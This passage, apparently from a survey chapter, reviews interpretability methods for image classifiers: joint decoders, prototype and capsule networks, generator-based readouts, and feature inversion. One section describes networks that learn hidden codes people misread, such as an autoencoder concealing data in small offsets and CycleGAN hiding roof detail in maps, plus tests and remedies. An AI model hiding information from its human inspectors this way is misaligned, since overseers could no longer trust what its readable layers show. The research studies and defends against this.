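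In Sabour and colleagues' network, the number at a given position can represent different properties for different digits. The decoder has 160 inputs, 16 for each digit, and each input has its own weights. The seventh number for a 4 and the seventh number for a 9 therefore enter through different weights, and nothing in training makes them represent the same property. Somebody who wanted to make every digit bolder would have to find the number that controls boldness separately for each of the ten digits.

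With the older decoder, changing the number at one position shrank the 7, stretched the 1 and rotated the 9. Rajasegaran, Jayasundara and colleagues (2019) changed the decoder's input in *DeepCaps* to fix this. Their decoder receives only the 32 numbers of the chosen capsule, without the zeros for the other classes, so all the classes share the same decoder weights. When they varied one of the 32 numbers between −0.075 and 0.075, every digit stretched vertically.

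Rajasegaran and colleagues say the shared meaning is guaranteed, which seems too strong. The decoder is non-linear, so the effect of one number can depend on the other 31. The 32 numbers also have to encode which digit to draw, since the position of the zeros no longer does. Still, their pictures show the approach works well for handwritten digits.

They also found it useful to start with the numbers that varied most across the digit collection. These numbers controlled properties of the whole digit, such as rotation, height and thickness, and their effects were easy to tell apart. The numbers that varied least controlled small local details, often several at once.

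The shared decoder is not better for every purpose. When Qin and colleagues compared decoders as attack detectors on CIFAR-10, the shared DeepCaps decoder missed slightly more attacks than the masked one. A decoder that received all the capsules at once missed the most.

### Decoding what stands for a whole class

The readouts so far all start from a particular image. If something the network has learned from the whole training set has the same form as h, a joint decoder can turn that into a picture too.

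In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017), Li, Liu and colleagues trained a classifier that compares each input with learned prototypes. The encoder compresses a 28 × 28 image of a digit into a list of 40 numbers, h. The network learns 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from h to each one. The class scores are weighted sums of these distances. Because a prototype has the same form as h, the decoder can draw it.

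The training objective for digits is

L = E + 0.05 · (R + R₁ + R₂)

E is the cross-entropy and R is the reconstruction loss, summed over pixels. R₁ is the squared distance from a prototype to the nearest encoded training image, averaged over the prototypes. R₂ is the squared distance from an encoded training image to the nearest prototype, averaged over the images.

Suppose h is a single number, three training images have features of 1, 2 and 9, and there are prototypes at 2 and 6. The first prototype coincides with an image and the second is 3 away from its nearest image, so R₁ = (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5. The images are 1, 0 and 3 away from their nearest prototypes, so R₂ = (1 + 0 + 9)/3 ≈ 3.3. Moving the second prototype from 6 to 9 reduces R₁ to 0, because both prototypes now match training images, and reduces R₂ to about 0.3, because every image is now within 1 of a prototype.

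Both terms were necessary. When Li and colleagues left out R₁ in an experiment with pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. When they left out only R₂, some prototypes resembled each other and the set no longer covered the range of images.

On digits, the network classified 99.22% of test images correctly. A version without the prototypes reached 99.24%, and one with neither prototypes nor decoder reached 99.23%, so being able to draw the prototypes barely reduced accuracy. The decoder also reconstructed images well, which matters because the picture of a prototype is only as trustworthy as the decoder that draws it. On training images, the summed squared error averaged 4.22 per image, or a typical error of about 7% of the black-to-white range at each pixel.

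Most of the decoded prototypes look like clear handwritten digits, including three styles of 6 and two of 3. The weights show how the network uses the prototypes to classify an image. The prototype that looks like a 0 has a weight of −25.66 for class 0, so the further an image is from that prototype, the lower its score for class 0. An image of a 0 is close to the prototype, so its score drops only a little.

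Somebody who saw only the picture of one prototype would probably misunderstand what the prototype does. It looks like a 2, but its weights are −2.69 for class 2, −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8, so distance from it lowers the scores for 7 and 8 more than the score for 2. Li and colleagues point out that the shape would look like a 7 if its tail were removed, and like an 8 if a line joined two of its ends.

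The car pictures were in colour, at 64 × 64 pixels, and the task was to tell which of eleven angles a car was seen from. The network was right for 93.5% of the 154 test images, against 94.2% without the decoder and prototypes, a difference of one image. All eleven decoded prototypes had the same average colour. Li and colleagues conclude from this that the network had learned to treat colour as unimportant for identifying the angle.

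That may be true, but R₂ could produce the same result in a network that keeps colour. If one prototype represents cars of every colour seen from the same angle, R₂ pulls it towards their average, just as squared error pulls a decoder's output towards grey where a pixel's colour is uncertain. Reconstructions of individual cars would be a better test, because they can only have the right colours if h contains information about colour.

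Veen, Hadjichristodoulou and Biehl, in *Interpreting Hybrid AI through Autodecoded Latent Space Entities*, give a clear example of a prototype that averages. They trained an autoencoder on digits before learning the prototypes, so this is not joint training, but the decoding works in the same way. They put 0 and 1 into one class and 2 and 3 into another. With one prototype per class, each decoded prototype looked like two digits superimposed. With two per class, each showed a single digit, although the training labels did not distinguish the digits within a class. Accuracy barely changed, from 91.5% to 92.9%. A prototype's appearance can therefore depend heavily on how many prototypes the designer allows, even when accuracy is similar.

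### Larger images and borrowed generators

A small decoder trained from scratch can produce an image of a digit, but a sharp photograph of a bird is much harder. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a pretrained image generator. Its system, VisCoIN, works with images of faces, birds and cars at 256 × 256 pixels.

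VisCoIN starts from a trained classifier and keeps its weights fixed. A small new network takes several of the classifier's hidden layers as input and computes 64 or 256 features called concepts. A final layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of the concepts, and a translator converts them into input for the generator, which produces the image. The concept network, final layer and translator train together, while the generator stays fixed. The reconstruction loss therefore shapes the concepts that VisCoIN uses for its own predictions, but it doesn't change the original classifier.

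To see what a concept represents, Parekh and colleagues multiply its value by up to 4 and compare the new picture with the ordinary reconstruction. Increasing one concept enlarged the red eye of a bronzed cowbird. Increasing another, which they named "eye squint", also gave the person more of a beard. People choose these names after looking at the pictures, so a name may leave out part of what the concept does.

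The table compares VisCoIN with FLINT, a concept network from 2021 whose ordinary decoder trains only on pixel error. FLINT shows its concepts through activation maximisation rather than through that decoder. Perceptual distance compares two images by their features in another trained network, and collection distance compares the statistics of all the reconstructions with those of the real images. Lower is better for all three reconstruction measures.

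| Images | System | Accuracy | Squared error | Perceptual distance | Collection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | FLINT | 87.3% | 0.051 | 0.533 | 30.5 |
| Faces | VisCoIN | 87.7% | 0.094 | 0.405 | 8.6 |
| Birds | FLINT | 77.2% | 0.113 | 0.712 | 53.2 |
| Birds | VisCoIN | 79.4% | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.9 |
| Cars | FLINT | 76.0% | 0.121 | 0.697 | 64.2 |
| Cars | VisCoIN | 79.9% | 0.179 | 0.488 | 6.8 |

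The original classifiers reached 87.7%, 80.6% and 82.3%, so VisCoIN loses at most about two percentage points. Its reconstructions look much more realistic than FLINT's, but their squared error is 42% to 84% higher. Blau and Michaeli describe this trade-off between realism and reconstruction accuracy.

The realism comes largely from the generator's own image prior, which supplies convincing feathers whether or not the concepts encode any information about them. Conversely, Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a concept will be hard to visualise if the generator can't produce the feature it represents.

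Some of the picture comes from outside the concepts, which control only nine of the generator's 14 input vectors. The other five come from a second set of features, used only to improve the reconstruction and not to make the prediction. Leaving this set out raised the squared error on birds from 0.161 to 0.187. Like the lateral connections in a ladder network, these extra features can add details to the picture that the classifying features don't contain.

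Parekh and colleagues also tested whether the readouts preserve the information the classifier uses. VisCoIN correctly classified 79% of the original bird photographs but 58% of its own reconstructions, so even these realistic pictures lose or change some of that information. The figure for FLINT's reconstructions was only 4.5%, although their squared error was lower. This suggests that pixel error is a poor measure of whether a readout keeps the features needed to distinguish 200 kinds of bird.

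Parekh and colleagues also set the concepts most relevant to a prediction to zero, decoded the result, and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The median fall for birds was 0.146, compared with 0.007 when they removed the same number of concepts at random. This is evidence that the pictures reflect what the concepts contribute to the prediction. But part of the training loss rewards reconstructions that the original classifier labels the same way as the input. Without that term, the fall was only 0.001. Doubling its weight raised the fall to 0.236, but the reconstructions looked less like the inputs. They suggest this may be because a strong weight encourages the system to draw spurious features that the classifier responds to.

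The choice of generator also affects the result. When the system for faces was retrained with an older generator, its accuracy stayed almost the same, but the median fall in probability grew from 0.17 to 0.37. We should therefore treat such figures as measurements of the concepts and the generator together.

Medical imaging is another possible use, though the decoder there often serves a different purpose. In *Comparative Analysis of Unsupervised and Supervised Autoencoders for Nuclei Classification*, Javadian, Aminparast and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder and a classifier together on images of cell nuclei from kidney cancer. The encoder compresses each nucleus into a code of 10 numbers, from which one branch predicts the cancer's grade and another reconstructs the image. The team uses reconstruction to help shape the code, and judges the code by how well it separates and grades the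 nuclei.

Their network reached a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 70%, compared with 64% for an earlier network without a decoder. It did better on the more aggressive grades and worse on grade 1. The earlier network trained on a larger and much less balanced set of nuclei, so we can't attribute the difference to the decoder.

Javadian and colleagues also cut each nucleus out of its surroundings before training, which avoids the background problem that Qin and colleagues expect with ordinary photographs. The mammography network described earlier similarly reconstructs only the region around a lesion. A joint decoder may work better on such crops than on whole scenes, but cutting out a nucleus also discards information about its position and neighbours.

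## How joint training changes the network being explained

The main objection to joint decoders is that they change the network they are meant to explain. A classifier trained on its own might drop the colour of a frog because the label doesn't depend on it. With a joint decoder, dropping the colour raises the reconstruction loss, so training pushes the encoder to keep it. The readout then shows a green frog, and a reader who takes it as evidence about the classifier trained on its own will wrongly conclude that that classifier keeps colour too.

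How much joint training matters depends on how much it changes the network's features, which researchers can measure by training the same network with and without the decoder's influence.

### Sweeping λ from 0 to 1

Rathjens and Wiskott trained about 10,000 networks, using 12 values of λ from 0 to 1, mostly close to 0 or 1. They trained each configuration at least five times. The networks were fully connected, convolutional, or vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let the features of each patch draw on the others. All three kinds were trained on MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. Only the convolutional networks and transformers were trained on CIFAR-10, because fully connected networks do badly on it.

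The networks trained with λ = 0 are the baseline. Their encoders learn only from the labels, so their decoders work like post-hoc decoders. The decoder has the same design at every λ, so if the reconstructions improve as λ rises, the improvement probably comes from changes in the encoder.

They did improve, in nearly every configuration. The results, which Rathjens and Wiskott give as box plots, follow this pattern:

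| λ | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Readouts from a code of three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Highest | Highest | Nearly the same typical picture for every member of a class |
| 0.2 | Slightly lower | Lower | Typical pictures with some individual details |
| 0.9 | Still good | Low, but not the lowest | Not shown |
| 1 | Lowest | Lowest | Many more individual details |

Accuracy dropped substantially only when λ was close to 1, while reconstruction error changed more evenly over the whole range. The convolutional networks, which were the best classifiers, became much worse at reconstruction as λ approached 0. The transformers were the best at reconstruction and lost accuracy sharply as λ approached 1.

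Accuracy is a poor test of whether a decoder has changed a classifier. Over most of the range of reconstruction weights, accuracy stays almost the same even as the encoder keeps more and more detail. Yet people sometimes use accuracy to choose the weight. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), which trains classifiers and decoders together on particle physics data and digits, sets the weight of the reconstruction terms to whatever gives the best classification. That is sensible for building a good classifier, but it doesn't keep the features close to those of a network without a decoder.

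Plotting each image's three-number code as a point in space also shows how the features change. At λ = 0, each class forms a nearly straight line from a common centre, so the ten classes look like a star. At λ = 0.2, the star remains, but the points scatter more widely around the lines. At λ = 1, the lines are gone and the classes are overlapping clouds. However, a three-number code can hold very little information, so these plots probably exaggerate what happens in larger networks.

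### More room, less conflict

The conflict shrinks as the code grows. With enough numbers in h, the fully connected networks came close to their best accuracy at every λ below 1. The networks with λ = 1, whose encoders never learned from labels, remained clearly less accurate.

Larger networks also lost less accuracy. When the code for each digit had 16 numbers, networks with four-layer encoders and decoders lost only a little accuracy, and only when λ was close to 1. Networks with one-layer encoders and decoders lost a lot, starting at about λ = 0.6.

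Rathjens and Wiskott also trained decoders on random projections, which are sums of the pixels with fixed random weights. For large codes, random projections gave better reconstructions than codes trained mainly to classify. Training on labels had therefore removed detail that random projections of the same size preserve, so the limited size of the codes doesn't fully explain the loss.

Some of the smallest networks were an exception to the general pattern and reconstructed digits worse as λ approached 1. With a code of six numbers, the decoder produced an average image of each digit at λ = 0, but a single blurred average of all the digits at λ = 1. Rathjens and Wiskott treat this as an outlier and suggest that a digit's label is unusually informative about its pixels. Training must also have found a suboptimal solution at λ = 1, since an encoder trained only to reconstruct could in principle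 have found the λ = 0 solution and done at least as well.

*Antagonism between Classification and Reconstruction Processes in Deep Predictive Coding Networks*, the conference version of the study, concludes that neither classification nor reconstruction benefits from the other. The two tasks compete for capacity but can coexist if there is enough of it. The paper examines only one shared layer, though, and says that other designs might still combine the tasks successfully.

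### When reconstruction improves the classifier

Le, Patterson and White (2018) come to the opposite conclusion in *Supervised Autoencoders*. They argue that reconstruction makes a classifier generalise better to data it hasn't trained on.

The theoretical argument is about stability. Suppose we train a network on t examples, replace one of them, and train again. The training method is β-uniformly stable if the loss on any new example differs by at most β between the two networks. A small β means no single training example has much influence, which limits the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data.

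Le and colleagues prove a bound on β for networks with a linear encoder, head and decoder, and equal weight on the two losses. It rests on six assumptions:

1. The inputs, targets and weights have limited size.
2. The reconstruction loss changes by at most σ_r times the change in the decoder's output.
3. The reconstruction loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, c. Squared error satisfies this with c = 2.
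4. If the encoder changes, the prediction loss changes by at most σ_p times the change in the decoder's output.
5. A weighted sum of n representative training examples can reproduce almost any input, and the squares of the weights add up to at most r.
6. Changes in the reconstruction error on those n examples are at most a times as large as the changes on the whole training set.

If the representative examples reproduce every input exactly, the bound simplifies to

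β = 2·a·n·r·σ_p·(σ_p + σ_r) / (c·t)

Otherwise the bound has extra terms, which also shrink in proportion to 1/t. Doubling the number of training examples therefore halves the bound if the other quantities stay the same.

In rough outline, replacing one of the t examples changes the average loss by an amount of order 1/t. Because the reconstruction loss is curved, such a small change can move its minimum only slightly, so the reconstructions of the representative examples barely change. Every other input is almost a combination of those examples, so its reconstruction barely changes either. By the fourth assumption, the prediction for that input can't change much.

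Bounds of this kind usually come from penalising large weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero. Le and colleagues expect reconstruction to distort the solution less, because features that help reconstruct the input are likely to help predict the label too. But the bound does not measure how accurate the predictions are. In the earlier example with one hidden unit, a code that stores only brightness is perfectly stable but useless for predicting shape.

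The experiments provide more direct evidence. Le and colleagues compared one-hidden-layer networks trained with and without a reconstruction loss on recordings of vowels, simulated particle collisions and MNIST digits. One version first compared each input with a set of reference points using a Gaussian kernel. The table gives test accuracy averaged over 20 random splits.

| Network | Vowels: without → with | Collisions: without → with | Digits: without → with |
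|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 52.5% → 55.0% | 76.4% → 76.5% | 91.2% → 92.2% |
| Sigmoid units | 87.0% → 90.7% | 76.9% → 77.8% | 92.5% → 94.5% |
| Rectifiers | 72.3% → 85.5% | 65.3% → 72.0% | 97.3% → 98.0% |
| Gaussian kernel | 74.9% → 92.5% | 77.4% → 77.3% | 95.5% → 96.7% |

For vowels with the Gaussian kernel, much of the gain in test accuracy seems to come from the reconstruction loss helping training find a better solution. Adding reconstruction raised accuracy on the training data from 82.4% to 93.2%, which wouldn't be expected from a method that only prevented overfitting. Better generalisation explains part of the gain, since the gap between training and test accuracy also shrank, from 7.5 points to 0.6.

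In *Supervised Autoencoders* (2018), networks with few hidden rectifier units did worse on greyscale CIFAR-10 images with a decoder than without one. This contradicts the paper's abstract, which states that reconstruction never harms performance. Networks with a decoder matched those without one when the hidden layer was about half the size of the input, and the largest were about two percentage points ahead. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer also noted that the benefit was clearest when the model had spare capacity, which it used for reconstruction instead of overfitting.

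The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that reconstruction hurts classification when the network has little capacity, and that the harm fades as capacity grows. They differ on whether large networks gain anything. This may be because reconstruction can help only if the classifier overfits or trains badly without it. The vowel dataset, where the gains were largest, has only 990 recordings. Rathjens and Wiskott used much larger datasets and evaluated the best version from each training run, which limits overfitting even without a decoder. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

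Differences in the loss weights may also matter. Le and colleagues got their best result with a deeper network on colour CIFAR-10 images by giving prediction a weight of 0.01 and reconstruction a weight of 1. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.99, in the range where Rathjens and Wiskott's classifiers lost accuracy, but the same λ can have different effects in different programs.

It makes little difference to the objection who is right about accuracy, because a decoder that improves a classifier has also changed it. If adding a decoder raises accuracy on the same vowel recordings from 74.9% to 92.5%, the networks with and without the decoder must give different answers for at least 17.6% of the recordings. Readouts from the more accurate network would be poor evidence about why the less accurate one makes its mistakes.

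### Does the conflict persist in large networks?

Results from larger networks are mixed too. *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification* (Zhang, Lee and Lee, 2016) added decoders to large classifiers, trained everything together, and improved the classifiers' accuracy. Before adding the decoders, it found that the classifiers' intermediate layers already preserved almost all the information in an image, except some local spatial detail. A joint decoder may have little to add at such layers, so the objection is probably weaker there than at a small final code.

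Zhang and colleagues trained the OpenVision 3 encoder to reconstruct images, match them to captions and write captions for them. Adding the reconstruction loss made no noticeable difference to the matching and captioning losses, and training on matching and captioning alone also reduced the reconstruction error considerably. This is good evidence that the tasks needn't conflict in a large encoder. Adding reconstruction may still change the features, though, since two encoders can match captions equally well and differ in how much background they keep.

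A more recent comparison did find that training an encoder to match images to text made its reconstructions worse. In *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of UniTok, which turns each image into 256 symbols from a vocabulary of 16,384. One version learned only to reconstruct images, and the other also learned to match them to text. The distance between the statistics of the reconstructions and those of real images was 1.86 for the first version and 2.23 for the second.

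UniTok's limited capacity could also explain this result. It encodes an image as 256 choices among 16,384 symbols. Each choice takes 14 bits, so the whole image gets 3,584 bits, or 448 bytes. OpenVision 3's features are continuous numbers with no such fixed limit. But the two systems are quite different, so other differences may be responsible.

### Capsule networks with and without a decoder

Capsule networks offer a different way to see what a decoder changes, because people can try to read their internal structure directly. Each lower-layer capsule detects a part of the object and divides its output among the capsules for the ten classes. The shares, called coupling coefficients, depend on the image. Ideally, they form a simple tree that shows which parts belong to which object.

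Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, measured how simple these trees are. They rounded the coupling coefficients to a few levels, so each image gave a string of symbols. Then they counted the different strings among the images the network assigned to each class. A standard capsule network produced 972 different strings for the digit 0. MNIST has about 1,000 test images of each digit, so nearly every 0 had its own tree.

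The REM method pushes unimportant weights to zero during training. This reduced the 972 strings to 40 and left accuracy on digits at 99.56%. The average entropy, which measures how varied the strings are, fell from 9.53 to 4.16 bits, equivalent to a drop from about 740 equally common strings per class to about 18.

These networks had no decoder. When Renzulli and colleagues trained with one, the improvement almost disappeared, and the entropy was nearly as high as in a standard network without REM. So adding a decoder to help explain the network made another part of it harder to understand. The researchers' explanation is that the decoder makes the capsules encode richer representations of the input. This fits the objection well, though they infer it from the entropy and don't measure the extra information.

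They then froze a network that had been trained with REM but without a decoder, and trained a decoder on its capsules. When they varied the numbers in a capsule, the decoded digits still changed smoothly in many of the ways seen in jointly trained capsule networks. The classifier had therefore kept a good deal of information about the digits' shape, even though no decoder had influenced its training.

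So at least some of what a joint decoder shows would have been in the features without joint training. Renzulli and colleagues give example pictures but no reconstruction errors, so we can't tell how much. Their experiment suggests a way for anyone with a joint decoder to check, by training the same classifier without it, freezing the weights, fitting a new decoder and seeing which details still appear.

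### Codes that people misread

Another risk of joint training is that the encoder and decoder can develop a code that works well between them but that people misread.

In *Distilled Representations Research Agenda*, Cunningham describes an autoencoder trained to compress strings of 2N binary digits into N numbers. An extra loss term pulls each number towards the digit in the same position in the first half of the string. The autoencoder learned to encode the second half in small variations around those values. A person who looked at the code would see numbers close to 0 and 1 and wrongly assume that it held only the first half.

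One way to do this (the numbers here are only an illustration) is to add 0.05 if the hidden digit is 1 and subtract 0.05 if it is 0:

| Visible digit | Hidden digit | Code | What a person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The decoder can recover both digits exactly. The code misses its preferred values by 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the loss. If the code carried no information about the hidden digits, the decoder's best output for each of them would be 0.5, giving a squared error of 0.25 on half the digits, or 0.125 on average. Hiding the information in the code therefore gives a loss 50 times smaller, and gradient descent will tend to find some version of this solution.

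The same thing happens with real images. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) studied two networks trained together, one to turn aerial photographs into street maps and the other to turn the maps back into photographs. In one example, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had all the dots in the right places. The first network had encoded them in the map as faint, fine-grained variations.

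Chu and colleagues revealed the code by altering the map. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, which people can't see, changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction, but smoother changes had little effect.

The same test should work on a joint decoder. If tiny random changes to h ruin the readout, h holds information in variations that people would ignore. Adding noise during training could discourage such codes. OpenVision 3 adds random noise to the features before decoding them. Zhang and colleagues add the noise to improve image generation, but noise much larger than 0.05 would also drown out the hidden digits in the table. The noise wouldn't help if the encoder could make all its features larger.

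A picture decoded from a hidden code can still be accurate, as it was for the dots on the roof. But hidden codes undermine any claim about the code itself, such as the claim that one number in a capsule represents only width. A classifier trained without a decoder can't develop a hidden code jointly with one, although its own later layers can play the same role, as Cunningham's next experiment shows.

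Cunningham's remedy is to train eight autoencoders separately, in the hope that each will hide the second half of the string in a different way, and then freeze their decoders and train a new encoder to work with all of them. In each batch, the new encoder's output goes to a randomly chosen decoder. If one decoder reads +0.05 as a hidden 1 and another reads it as a hidden 0, the encoder can't use that value to send the hidden digit to both. But all the decoders read the visible digits the same way, so the encoder can still transmit those.

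This worked on the binary strings. The new encoder learned to transmit the first half quickly and mostly failed to transmit the second. The method still worked when fewer than one string in 50 came with a preferred code. Cunningham reports that several other set-ups failed, including ones with weaker encoders. The method always requires training several autoencoders, and it fails if separately trained networks happen to hide information in the same way.

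A follow-up on photographs of birds, *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), found that they often do. Here the network first predicts 109 visible features, such as a spotted wing, and then uses only those predictions to choose among 200 species. There is no image decoder, but the part that chooses the species can agree on a code with the part before it in the same way. Cunningham compared joint training with a version that blocks the gradient from the species prediction to the feature predictions:

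| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy when human labels replace the predicted features |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | About 70% | About 15% |
| Gradient blocked | About 40% | About 30% |

The jointly trained network was much better at identifying bird species, but it depended on feature values that didn't mean what their names suggested. Cunningham then fed the feature predictions of one jointly trained network into the species predictor of another. The predictor worked almost as well as it did with its own network's features, so the two networks had learned nearly the same hidden code.

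Both networks had started from the same pretrained image classifier. Networks trained from scratch did not share a code, but they were also much less accurate. The multiple-decoder remedy may therefore be least effective for pretrained networks, the kind people are most likely to use.

*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) instead penalises the total information that the readable layer holds about the image, while preserving what is needed to predict the label. This doesn't depend on different networks learning different codes. But because the penalty covers every kind of information, it could also remove details that somebody wanted to see.

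### If the jointly trained network is the one in use

People who build interpretability into a network train it with a decoder and then use that same network, so the readout is about the right network. This is a good reply to the objection that the decoder changes the network, because they aren't trying to explain the classifier they would have trained without it. Renzulli and colleagues make a related case for capsule networks, whose explanations come from the architecture instead of from a method applied afterwards.

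I think this reply succeeds, provided that the encoder's weights really are the same.

If an engineer fine-tunes the encoder after removing the decoder, or uses the joint network as a stand-in for a classifier already in service, the objection applies again. Otherwise, the remaining question is how much accuracy joint training loses, and the prototype classifier for digits described earlier lost almost none.

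The reply doesn't establish that the classification head uses what the decoder shows. Both receive h, but they can rely on different parts of it. In the earlier example with two hidden units, one unit stores brightness and the other stores shape. The decoder reproduces the brightness perfectly, but the head, which predicts only shape, doesn't use it.

The extra room in a larger code lets the two tasks coexist, but it can also hold details that appear in the readout and play no part in the decision. The smallest of Rathjens and Wiskott's fully connected networks have a linear head, which computes each of the ten class scores as a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If h has 512 numbers, it can change in at least 512 − 10 = 502 independent directions without affecting any score, and a decoder can use all of them.

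To test whether a detail matters, researchers have to change it in h and see whether the class scores change, as Parekh and colleagues did when they set concepts to zero. Concept bottleneck models, like the bird classifier, avoid part of the problem by making every decision pass through the readable layer. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that a component can predict a concept and still encode other information, and Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe how models exploit such unintended information. The decisions of these models depend on the readable features, but possibly on information in them that their names don't mention.

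## Recovering an image from its features by optimisation

Feature inversion by optimisation leaves the trained classifier unchanged, so it avoids the main objection to joint decoders. However, many images can match the recorded features, and the features alone don't determine which one the search returns.

### How the search works

1. Run an image x through the trained network and record the features h = f(x) at the chosen layer.
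2. Fill a new image z with random noise.
3. Run z through the network and compute d(f(z), h) + R(z). Here d measures the mismatch between the two sets of features. R is a regulariser, a penalty that is large when z looks unlike a natural image.
4. Use backpropagation to adjust the pixels of z, instead of the network's weights, so that this total falls.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times or more.
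6. Start again from different noise and compare the results.

The search does not use x after the first step, so everything in the final image comes from h, the network's weights, the regulariser or the random start.

The last two can matter a lot. Suppose, for example, that an image has two pixels and the network computes one feature, h = x₁ + x₂. If h = 4, then (4, 0), (2, 2), (0, 4) and every other pair that adds up to 4 match it exactly.

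Without a regulariser, the starting image determines which image is recovered. The mismatch (z₁ + z₂ − 4)² has the same derivative with respect to each pixel, so gradient descent always changes both pixels by equal amounts. It ends at (2.5, 1.5) if it starts at (1, 0), and at (0.5, 3.5) if it starts at (0, 3).

Suppose the search also penalises squared size, z₁² + z₂². The penalty is 16 for (4, 0) and (0, 4) but only 8 for (2, 2). Every matching pair has the form (2 + t, 2 − t) and a penalty of 8 + 2t², so (2, 2) has the lowest penalty. Searches from every start now end there, even if the original image was (4, 0). The feature holds only the sum, and the even split comes from the penalty. Agreement between repeated searches is therefore not enough to show that h determines a detail.

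The penalty also makes the match slightly worse. If it has a weight of 0.1, the total is lowest when both pixels are about 1.90, which gives a feature of 3.81 instead of 4.

### Total variation and other regularisers

Researchers inverted small neural networks by similar methods as early as 1986. Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the idea to modern image classifiers and added regularisers that favour natural-looking images. They argue that a classifier discards much low-level detail, and that the regulariser can restore some of it to make the picture easier to interpret. The restored detail is typical of photographs in general and may not match the photograph that produced h.

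Their main regulariser is total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. For each pixel, let a be the difference from the pixel to its right and b the difference from the pixel below. Total variation is the sum of (a² + b²)^(β/2) over all pixels, where β = 1 gives the standard version. A single row of five pixels shows what the exponent does:

| Row of pixels | Penalty with β = 1 | Penalty with β = 2 |
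|---|---|---|
| Hard edge: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ramp: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Speckle: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 |

Both versions discourage speckle. With β = 1, the penalty for a hard edge is no greater than for a ramp, but this version left isolated spikes wherever the network sampled the image sparsely. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges, because the penalty for a ramp is then a quarter of that for a hard edge. A blurred edge in one of these pictures may therefore come from the regulariser, even if the features record the edge precisely.

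A second penalty keeps the pixel values within a normal range. In their longer follow-up, Mahendran and Vedaldi also used jitter, which shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step. This counteracts the heavy downsampling in a network's early layers and generally makes the pictures sharper.

### Inverting AlexNet layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted their copy of AlexNet at 20 stages, counting each convolution, rectifier, pooling and normalisation step separately. They used 100 photographs that were not in the network's training set. The table gives the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the features of two different photographs.

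| Layer | Mismatch | What the pictures kept |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 10.0% | Essentially the whole photograph |
| Third convolutional | 14.4% | A faithful but fuzzier photograph |
| Fifth convolutional | 25.7% | A faithful photograph, fuzzier still |
| First fully connected | 18.6% | Parts similar to those in the original, but not identical |
| Second fully connected | 17.1% | Similar parts, sometimes repeated or moved |
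| Class scores | 8.5% | Some recognisable parts |

The class scores have the smallest mismatch, but their pictures are among the least like the originals. This makes sense because the search can adjust over 150,000 pixel values to match only 1,000 scores. A small mismatch shows that the search succeeded, but it doesn't show that the layer preserved the photograph's details. Features can also change a lot with little visible change in the image. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) substantially moved the features of AI-generated paintings with changes that people could barely see.

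The images become fuzzier at deeper layers, but some of the fuzziness at the fifth convolutional layer may come from the total variation penalty. Mahendran and Vedaldi made this penalty 100 times stronger for the last eight stages than for the first six, partly because the pictures then looked more meaningful. The strong penalty would have raised the first layer's mismatch from 10.0% to 40.8%. With the weak penalty, the deep layers still matched very accurately, but the images hardly looked natural, a problem discussed in a later section.

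Repeated searches using the deepest layers' features for a photograph of a flamingo produced several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. This is some evidence of invariance, as it suggests that these layers record which parts are present more precisely than where they are. Some of the variation could also come from searches that got stuck in different local optima, as the follow-up acknowledges.

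The same method can invert part of a layer if the mismatch includes only the features in that part. When Mahendran and Vedaldi matched only the central 5 × 5 block of positions, the region they recovered was sometimes much smaller than the area that could in theory affect those features. They also inverted two groups of channels that AlexNet's early layers process separately. One group produced broad areas of colour and the other produced fine patterns of light and dark, although no term in the training objective encourages this division.

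### An untrained network as the image prior

Total variation captures very little of what makes an image look natural. In *Deep Image Prior*, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) replaced it with the structure of an untrained convolutional network.

The generator network g receives a fixed block of random noise and outputs an image. For each picture, the search starts with random values for g's weights θ and adjusts these weights, rather than the pixels, to minimise d(f(g(θ)), h), with no separate penalty. The weights of the classifier f stay fixed.

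The generator has about two million weights and can reproduce almost any image, including pure noise, but gradient descent reaches some images much sooner than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels scrambled, and white noise. It approached the first two much faster than the last two. A search that stops early therefore tends to return an image that looks like a photograph.

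The number of optimisation steps is thus part of the prior. When Ulyanov and colleagues fitted the generator to a picture damaged by JPEG compression, its output after 2,400 steps reproduced most of the picture without the blocky artefacts. After 50,000 steps, it reproduced the artefacts too.

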